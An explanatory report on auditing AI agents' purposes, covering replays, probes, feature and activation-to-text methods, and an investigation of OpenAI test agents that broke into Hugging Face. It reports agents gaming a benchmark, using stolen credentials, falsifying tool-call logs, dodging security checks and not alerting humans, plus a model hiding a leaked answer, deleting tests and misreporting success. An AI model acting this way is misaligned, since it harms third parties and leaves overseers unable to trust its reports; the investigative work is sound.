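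A smaller gap between the two rates would leave much more doubt. If the agent also collected diagnoses in 40 of 100 replays without the instruction, the instruction would have made the difference in between 22 and 60 of the 62 cases, or 35% to 97%. More replays would make the two rates more precise but would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the instruction.

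### What to test first

Testing more changes takes more runs. The clinic's basic comparison takes 200. Resampling a 40-sentence transcript 100 times per sentence takes 4,000, not counting any repeats needed to keep a removed idea from returning. Testing every combination of six possible causes takes 64 versions, or 6,400 runs at 100 per version. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring, and suggest concentrating samples on the most useful points.

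An organisation with many similar runs can spread the resampling across them. Macar and colleagues did this to study how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a CV, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. A clinic could do the same with hundreds of bookings to learn which considerations usually affect its agent's decisions, although this would reveal less about any one booking.

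Investigators can start with the agent's reasoning when choosing what to change. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on whether worrying behaviour has a harmful motive, recommends looking for possible explanations in the reasoning and then testing them by changing the environment. The reasoning doesn't have to be faithful for this purpose, because the replays test those explanations. But the reasoning may leave out the real cause, so investigators should also test inputs that the agent never mentions. For example, when Karvonen and colleagues edited prompts, they found that the names of two parameters had caused one error.

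The list should also include innocent explanations. UK AISI notes that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding, without deliberately acting against anyone's intentions. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives and unintended nudges can make a model appear to have a motive of its own. At the clinic, the request "Sort out this week's follow-ups" might have led the agent to gather background information on each patient. An investigator could test this by changing the request to "Book the missing appointments and do nothing else" and replaying the run, first with the email's instruction and then without it.

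Investigators should write down which changes they will test and which outcomes they will measure before they run the replays. If they test 20 changes that have no effect, on average one will still appear to matter at the 95% level. They can guard against this by testing any apparent effect again with new replays. At the clinic, this would take another 200 runs for each change.

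## Evidence from inside the model

A replay shows which changes alter an agent's behaviour, but not what the model computed before a tool call. To study that computation, an investigator can examine the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers, one for each token, that each layer updates. If the booking agent writes about appointment dates while it prepares to collect diagnoses, its activations may contain some representation of the diagnoses.

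An investigator can recompute the activations, apart from small numerical differences, by running the same model over the saved transcript, even if nobody saved them at the time. This doesn't require calling any tools again, so it matters less that the clinic's calendar has since filled up. But the transcript must include the full stated reasoning, and the investigator needs the weights (the model's learned parameters) of the version that ran that morning.

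### How to read activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations. In the simplest kind, researchers label examples as having the property or not, then fit a list of weights w and a constant b:

```
probability of the property  =  sigmoid( w · h + b )
```

Here h is the activation, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The booking agent's developer could train a probe on runs in which the agent followed an instruction in an email and runs in which it ignored one. A high score for run B would mean that its activations resemble those from runs in which the agent followed the instruction.

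Researchers can find features without labelling data first by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each of the model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each direction is a feature. Researchers name it after the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name is an interpretation.

An attribution graph connects active features to one another and to the output, with an estimate of how much each contributed. At the clinic, it might show a path from the email to the tool call. Researchers can check a path by changing a feature on it and seeing whether the output changes.

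Other methods turn activations into text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, in which a verbaliser describes an activation in words and a reconstructor turns the words back into an activation. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that the verbaliser's descriptions may contain made-up details. Anthropic treats a concept as solid evidence only if it appears consistently in the descriptions, especially at several tokens.

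| Method | What an auditor needs besides the weights and transcript | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of the property | The activations contain information that predicts the property |
| Learned feature | A trained autoencoder and the texts behind the feature's name | The activation resembles those the texts produce |
| Attribution graph | Features across the model's layers and estimates of their effects | There is a candidate path from input to output |
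| Activation-to-text | A trained verbaliser | The activation may represent what the text describes |

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write out reasoning after they have settled on an answer. They cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at successive points and predicted the final answer in three ways. A probe used the activations up to that point, a forced-answer test made the model answer immediately, and a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the text so far. The monitor could decline to name an answer if the text did not yet indicate one.

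Simple probes that used one token's activation performed near chance, but an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, succeeded. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early in the reasoning, well before the monitor was. On graduate-level science questions, all three improved more gradually. The table gives the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose, where zero means the rates were the same.

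| Model | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as though it were undecided. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 a multiple-choice question about what "New World Order" meant, a probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

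A model can still change its answer after the probe has predicted it with high confidence. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for one answer, but the model then identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

According to the abstract, backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's predictions. The detailed figures for DeepSeek-R1 are less clear-cut. Such moments made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above, and 4.5% of steps in the others. When the activations shifted and the text showed a change of mind, neither consistently came first.

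The booking agent may have decided on an easy step, such as opening a record, before it wrote a reason. The reason could still be accurate, because a model can decide early and then correctly report why. The study tested only multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well the method would work on an agent choosing among many possible tool calls.

In 2025, Anthropic applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Šekrst (2026) recounts in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* that the model sometimes made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The attribution graph showed a different computation from the one the model had written out. This happened even with ordinary queries that gave the model no reason to deceive anyone.

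### Finding unspoken concepts and testing their effects

Finding a concept in the activations does not show that the model used it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this by changing the concepts they found. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later:

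```
J        =  average of  ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)      (over 1,000 texts and all positions t′ ≥ t)

readout  =  softmax( W · norm( J · h ) )
```

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation h at position t would affect the model's final layer at the same or a later position. Averaging over many texts shows what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say. W converts the result into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

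For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout contained "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation's "spider" component with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that also required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time with Haiku 4.5.

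Some concepts appeared in the readout even during tasks that did not use them. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French, and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Conversely, the model broke lines of text at the right width although no character count appeared in the readout.

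One of the cases, a test of Claude Opus 4.5, resembles the clinic's. The model searched the web, received fabricated results and did not mention them in its reply. The readout for those results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently recognised them as a prompt injection. If the clinic's email produced the same words, it would be harder to argue that the agent honestly mistook the email for an instruction. The absence of those words would be consistent with an honest mistake but would not prove one.

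Concepts that an agent doesn't mention can also affect what it does. In an office scenario like the one Macar and colleagues used, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the components for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising that the situation was artificial had therefore helped to restrain the model, though it still did not attempt blackmail in 93% of runs without that recognition.

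### Internal evidence about particular actions

The Mythos Preview system card applies these methods to individual actions by early versions of the model. In one session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted this figure without disclosing the leak, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

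Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, and takes this as a sign that the leak was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. When the model chose the margin of error, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active. The verbaliser's output described a need to avoid appearing to know the true answer.

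A reader of the transcript could have discovered the concealment without the internal evidence, because the model had written about how plausible its margin should look. The internal evidence is most useful for judging whether the search was an accident. But the finding on that question depends on features being inactive, and the dictionary may lack the relevant feature.

In a second case, the model had to complete a task without macros but used them anyway, and defined an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`. It wrote nothing about being checked, but the verbaliser described the variable as a marker "to signal to potential checkers" and as a possible attempt to cheat detection. Anthropic states that it did not test whether this unspoken reasoning about a grader affected what the model did.

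The methods can also give conflicting results. In a third case, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify tests, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser in this case because the references were so frequent, and suspects that its autoencoder is too small to have learned the feature. However, the model had read in the task's instructions that most of its reward would come from passing tests, so the verbaliser's references may partly have reflected those instructions.

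Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. According to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The system card also describes the actions as serving the user's goals, so this awareness does not show that the model had abandoned its authorised purpose.

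### Whether reasoning takes place in the text

If models can settle on answers and work through unwritten steps internally, their written reasoning may be a poor guide to the causes of their actions. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default study the sequence of hidden states and treat the text as a partial report. Wang compares this view with two rivals. One is that models reason mainly through the written steps, and the other is that they benefit mainly from extra computation, whether or not it takes the form of text.

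Some of the studies Wang cites used hidden states to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing its reasoning. In others, researchers improved a model's reasoning by strengthening a few internal features, without asking it to write out any steps. These interventions matter more to the argument than the predictions do, because hidden states also produce the written reasoning. Finding information there first therefore doesn't mean that the text has no effect.

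There is also good evidence for the rival views. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens provide much of the benefit of written reasoning, which supports the extra-computation view, although Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from rows of dots. The written steps clearly matter in systems that force the answer to depend on them, for example by passing them to a symbolic solver. Gurnee and colleagues also found that suppressing the concepts in the readout damaged a model's school mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps. They suggest that the text then holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

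Wang accepts that the written steps may matter more when a task forces a model to use explicit tool plans or store intermediate results outside itself. Wang also concedes that many of the supporting experiments did not hold the amount of computation constant, and would reconsider if properly matched experiments repeatedly showed that changing the text had more effect than changing the hidden states.

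Much of an agent's work is of this explicit kind, since it writes its tool calls and reads the results as text. But Jia and Mu's results suggest that how much an agent depends on what it has written may differ from one step to the next. An auditor who wants to explain one call therefore needs evidence about that call, whichever view is right in general.

### From an active feature to a purpose

Suppose the developer finds that a feature labelled "collecting private data" was strongly active when the agent opened record 4471. This fits run B, but the feature might also be active in a run where the agent reads the email and ignores it, because the email mentions collecting diagnoses.

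When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's training, it flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. It then had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the feature's concept or writing fiction. The workspace study met a similar ambiguity when Claude Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct one. The word "hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool had returned anything, because the instructions had described tool calls as private.

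A feature's label may also overstate what the feature represents. Anthropic looked for features that matched a list of concepts, such as deception and reward hacking, so its results partly reflect what was on the list. In one session, a safety check blocked a setting in a script, and the model planned another way to include it. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

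An active feature may even inhibit an action. In another session, Mythos Preview searched for credentials that it had not been given. When researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less because it more often refused and flagged the task as unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but then the model pursued the task by ordinary means. An auditor who knew only that the feature was active could not tell whether it was encouraging the search or restraining it.

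Proving that a representation caused an action does not prove that it was the action's purpose. Amplifying the model's representations of feeling peaceful or relaxed made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, but the model did not delete files in order to feel relaxed. In Davidson's example, the climber's wish to live likewise caused his action without being its purpose.

A better test is to change the suspected goal and see what the agent does. Just before the call, the developer could replace "diagnosis" with "appointment" in the activations, then let the run continue with simulated tools. If the agent copied the date instead of the diagnoses, the "diagnosis" concept had helped determine what it took from the page. The developer should also try unrelated swaps of the same size, since any disturbance might change the agent's behaviour. The hospital could then check the finding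 by replaying the run without the email's instruction.

### How often internal evidence misleads

There is usually no independent record of what an activation represents, so researchers can't easily count a method's errors. They can instead test the method on a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. When Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to write malicious code, the readout contained "secretly" and "trick". Such tests show that the method can detect a planted fault, but not how often it would suggest one in an agent that doesn't have it.

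Comparing methods doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic used both a probe and a verbaliser to detect whether Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested, and the two agreed only weakly. The verbaliser also indicated such recognition in seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary internal use. If all seven were mistakes, and mistakes occurred independently, the chance of at least one in a run of 100 turns would be

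```
1 − (1 − 7 / 2,700)^100  ≈  23%
```

Looking for more concepts increases the chance of a false finding. An investigator who lists the ten highest-scoring words at each of 25 layers for every token in a 10,000-token transcript gets 2.5 million words, and "secret" or "fake" could easily be among them. As with replays, investigators should therefore choose the concept, tokens and threshold before running the test, and run the same test on ordinary bookings.

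Suppose, for illustration, that the feature is active in 80% of test runs where the agent obeys a planted email and in 8% of ordinary bookings. Finding it active would raise the odds of improper collection relative to booking tenfold, because the first rate is ten times the second. If the auditor started at 99 to 1 in favour of booking, the odds would still favour booking by about 10 to 1.

A hospital that uses a closed model has neither the weights nor the activations, so it depends on the developer to run these tests and decide what to disclose. It could run them itself on an open-weight model. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face site, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on such a model. A few striking words from the disputed run would be weak evidence on their own, so the hospital should also ask how often the same words appeared in ordinary bookings and whether changing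 the concept changed the agent's next call.

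## What investigators learned from the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators later read the agents' reasoning and records of their actions, and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The case tests on a large scale whether agents' stated reasoning can reveal their purpose when their actions fit more than one purpose.

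### The authorised task and the departure from it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other approach, so the authorised purpose was to get the flag through that vulnerability only. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

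ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the specified vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

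| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task starts the main message board, and others soon work out how to compute the flag for any task |
| 9 July | Agents take over a customer's sandbox on the cloud platform Modal and use it to reach the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more join them |
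| 12 July | Many agents stop running at about 01:30, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |

The agents could compute correct flags two days before they broke into Hugging Face. Their messages and reasoning show that they went on because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by the wrong route. They had come to believe this after reading the benchmark's paper, and they wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed.

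An auditor who saw only the agents' actions might have concluded that the attack had nothing to do with the benchmark, since the agents already had what they needed to pass it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, intention depends on what the actor believes. The decisive belief here was false, so an auditor could not have inferred it from how the benchmark actually worked.

### What the investigators had to read

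The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the message board, identified the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of three, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found the writers of six. The selected transcripts therefore covered a minority of the attack, as the investigators said in their draft.

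OpenAI then supplied a larger set, which it had chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues repeated the test with 100 new messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators conclude that the agents in this set wrote well over 95% of the messages in the period, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the first figure could be as low as about 95%, which would still be good coverage.

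The test works because the messages and transcripts are separate records of the same events. The hospital could similarly sample 100 calendar entries and try to trace each one to a transcript. If it could trace only 20, it would know that most of its agent's bookings were missing from the transcripts, however thorough those transcripts looked.

### Whether the agents knew they were out of bounds

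Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task.

These statements matter because the actions alone could have an innocent explanation. Agents received requests and assignments through the board and may have taken them for instructions, as the booking agent might with a malicious email. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. But when an agent writes that the user has not authorised the target, it is hard to argue that it misunderstood the limits of its authority.

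It is less certain how many agents knew the attack was not permitted. The investigators tested for awareness on only 10 to 30 transcripts from the early set of 285. If no agent in 30 random transcripts thought the attack was permitted, up to about 10% of all agents could still have thought so, or up to about 26% if only 10 transcripts were tested. The uncertainty is larger than this because the early set was not a random sample of the attackers.

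Ethical concerns seldom stopped the agents. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another had obtained a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It refrained from doing either but continued to explore them. A third proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and requested the board's consent. A fourth vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third complied. The agents could therefore recognise a limit and keep to it, which makes it harder to attribute the rest of the attack to a failure to understand limits.

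### Why the agents joined the attack

The investigators studied the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. They used a language model to tag every reason for joining that it found in the agents' transcripts.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
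| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two tags, so the tags alone do not show which reason mattered more. The model also classified each agent by its main motive. It labelled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer or get its source code, and about 30% as trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues warn that they did not have time to inspect these classifications carefully, and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want another agent's transcript because it contained a solution, or because it showed how the scorer had treated that solution.

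The main finding doesn't depend entirely on the tags. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to expect a legitimate solution to steal. They could also already compute the flag, but they attacked Hugging Face anyway. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, this means that obtaining the flag cannot have been their whole purpose.

One agent's later behaviour fits the same explanation. This agent, a major coordinator on the board, was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the target programs. When the agents it had sent to investigate found none, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. This resembles a replay with the suspected goal removed. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so the agent may simply have run out of budget.

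The agents often had no definite plan for using what they found. The first agent to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that old logs might contain something new, that it had a large budget, and that it could help the others. Reasoning like this is too vague for an auditor to assign each agent one specific purpose.

### When purposes pass between agents

Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help others. In one kind of experiment, an agent risked failing its own task to learn about the scoring process. One agent still had a large budget when others urged it to take part in such an experiment. It concluded "Sacrifice rational," reasoning that its own chance of success might already be close to zero.

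The usual explanation, that an agent cheats to raise its own score, doesn't account for actions that the agent expected to lower that score or that could bring a benefit only after its run had ended. Wijk and colleagues found many statements in the agents' reasoning about helping "peers" or the "collective", but very few cases of explicit trade. They did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

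Because the agents divided the work, a single transcript could also be a poor guide to the purpose of the actions in it. While it was active, the coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received an assignment that originated with the coordinating agent, sometimes through other agents. To find the purpose of such an assignment, an auditor would have to trace it back through the message board to the agent that first issued it, as with the clinic's scheduling agent.

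### Whether anyone considered telling a human

The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that tried to alert humans to the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. They found ten possible cases and judged only three to six of them genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

According to the model that analysed the cases, the agents had different reasons for not alerting a human. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a human and did not look for one. One of them wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead and treated it as a reasonable authority.

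The search could have missed some cases of agents considering reporting, but it would have had to miss nearly all of them for such cases to be common. If it found only half, the true number would be between six and 12, or less than 1% of the transcripts. If it found only one in ten, the share would still be below 5%. The conclusion that agents rarely considered reporting is therefore more reliable than the split between motives, which a modest number of wrong labels could change considerably.

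The reasoning also helped investigators work out whom the agents wanted to deceive. The agents often discussed how to avoid automated security checks, but investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents wanted to avoid detection by humans. In the clearest cases, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

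### False entries in the transcripts

Some agents tampered with the record of their own tool calls, so the transcript no longer matched what had happened. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. These cases were all small tests and easy to recognise. More extensive falsification could be harder to detect, so the investigators do not rule out having missed some.

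The agents said they wanted to fool the scorer they believed would read their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with the record, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%. Some also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but investigators found no case where this changed the transcripts they read.

A tool-call log loses its main advantage over stated reasoning if the agent can interfere with the system that writes the log. In this case, the reasoning was sometimes better evidence than the log, because agents wrote openly about the false entries they were creating.

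The agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Investigators looked for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of any. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why, but offer some guesses. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, so the models may have learned not to care whether a scorer reads it. Alternatively, the agents may have based their idea of the scorer on the benchmark's paper or on general knowledge of how such scorers work.

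On either explanation, the agents' openness depended on their circumstances, and they might have written their reasoning differently if they had expected the scorer to read it. Even candid reasoning can leave out a cause of the behaviour, as the hint tests showed. In this case, though, the agents' reasoning about the scorer agrees with other evidence, namely the messages they sent and the work they did over several days.

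### Missing activity and uncertain times

Most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. The agents' software environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's memory. The investigators estimate that these resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after discovering the board. One agent later reasoned about messages it had evidently written but did not remember sending. Other transcripts broke off early, so the investigators often could not tell what an agent finally submitted.

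OpenAI's copy of the message board was also incomplete. OpenAI estimates that it contained at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through the repository, but the agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the repository. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but cannot rule it out.

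The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent saw the current time, such as in a reply from a website. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The order of events matters when working out what caused an action, because an agent cannot have acted on a message that another agent had not yet written. An auditor could rely on the order of two events an hour apart where a transcript has many known times, but perhaps not near its end.

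### How AI agents analysed the transcripts

Nobody could have read this much text in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. A search for one kind of behaviour worked as follows:

1. The model read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that seemed to show the behaviour.
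2. For each entry, it explained the context, assigned a subcategory where one applied, and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions.
4. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

The investigators ran 12 such searches over the full set. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the searches.

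The analysis contained serious errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search found 96 cases but still missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

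GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which is a more worrying fault for an audit of purpose. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as something harmless. The first analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysing agent thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. It treated the attackers' approval of one another as a form of authorisation. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either analysing agent was lying, but they fear that such errors made their overall picture too charitable.

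GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them, and note that reading about agents that colluded might have made it more likely to mislead them. They noticed no lies, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

A model from a different developer would have been less likely to share the same faults. The investigators could also have labelled a random sample of the 100 motive cases themselves and compared their labels with the model's to estimate how common its errors were. They believe a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but the investigation would have taken far longer.

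### Why the investigators could not test the motives directly

The obvious next step would have been to replay an agent's run, telling it in advance how the scorer worked, and see whether it still joined the attack. The investigators could not do this because they could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and research access was restricted. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but only about 5% of the agents had run on it, and its behaviour would have been weak evidence about the main model.

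The conclusions about motive therefore rest on what the agents wrote and did. Wijk and colleagues report no evidence from the model's activations, so they could not check whether an agent that wrote about the scorer also had an unstated aim. Anthropic did have evidence of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview.

### What Hugging Face could infer from its own logs

Hugging Face, as the target, investigated the attack without the attacking agents' reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company's anomaly detection used a language model to sort real warnings from routine noise, and that several warnings together revealed the intrusion. Analysis agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. At that point,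 Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a technical timeline. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports about 17,600 recovered actions. An interactive replay from Hugging Face groups the exact total of 17,613 into about 6,280 clusters. The agents may have taken other actions that Hugging Face could not recover.

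The two reconstructions agree on the general course of events. Hugging Face's replay begins in a third-party sandbox on 9 July, the same day Wijk and colleagues give for the takeover of the Modal sandbox. Both show activity peaking on 11 July. This agreement is useful because the two sides worked from different records. Agents that falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts could not have changed Hugging Face's logs by doing so.

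The accounts differ on motive. According to the summary Schneier quotes, Hugging Face believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation by stealing the test solutions. This was a reasonable inference from the agents' actions. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that the only customer content they accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI also explained the attack at first as an attempt to obtain the reference solutions.

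| Account | Main evidence about motive | Motive inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | About 17,600 actions and what the agents accessed | Stealing the test solutions |
| Wijk and colleagues, August | Transcripts with reasoning, and messages between agents | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |

Hugging Face was right that the agents wanted to cheat the evaluation, and the finding that 30% of them mainly wanted solutions or transcripts partly supports the rest of its account. But an agent could open the same dataset for either aim, just as an agent could open patient 4471's record for either the appointment date or the diagnoses. Hugging Face could establish from its logs what the agents took, and probably that they wanted to cheat, but not what they hoped to learn from the data. Its summary also refers to "the agent", while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700.

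OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day as the independent one, describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluations. That is accurate if solving an evaluation means getting a passing grade, but misleading if it means doing the authorised task, because the agents spent much of their effort making forbidden solutions look permitted. OpenAI's report also discusses reward hacking, in which a model obtains a reward without doing the intended work, and that term better describes what the transcripts show.

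### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI invited the investigators, chose the period they would examine, and agreed on seven questions with them. It could remove any non-public information from their report, and it commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. It did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free computing credits. Critics could object that the company under investigation decided what the public could learn about it.

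The limits on quotation especially affect the evidence about purpose. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI let them publish only 30, citing intellectual property, so they paraphrased others. They marked each paraphrase and noted where they were unsure of the meaning, but readers cannot check from a paraphrase whether an agent wrote that the scorer was its reason for attacking or merely mentioned it in passing.

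The investigators also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this influenced some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims. They add that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

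There is some evidence that the investigators could press OpenAI for more. When their message test showed that most of the relevant activity was missing, they reported this, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied the larger set. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted, and they noticed no sign of redaction. This makes the findings within the agreed scope more credible, but it doesn't help with the questions the scope excluded.

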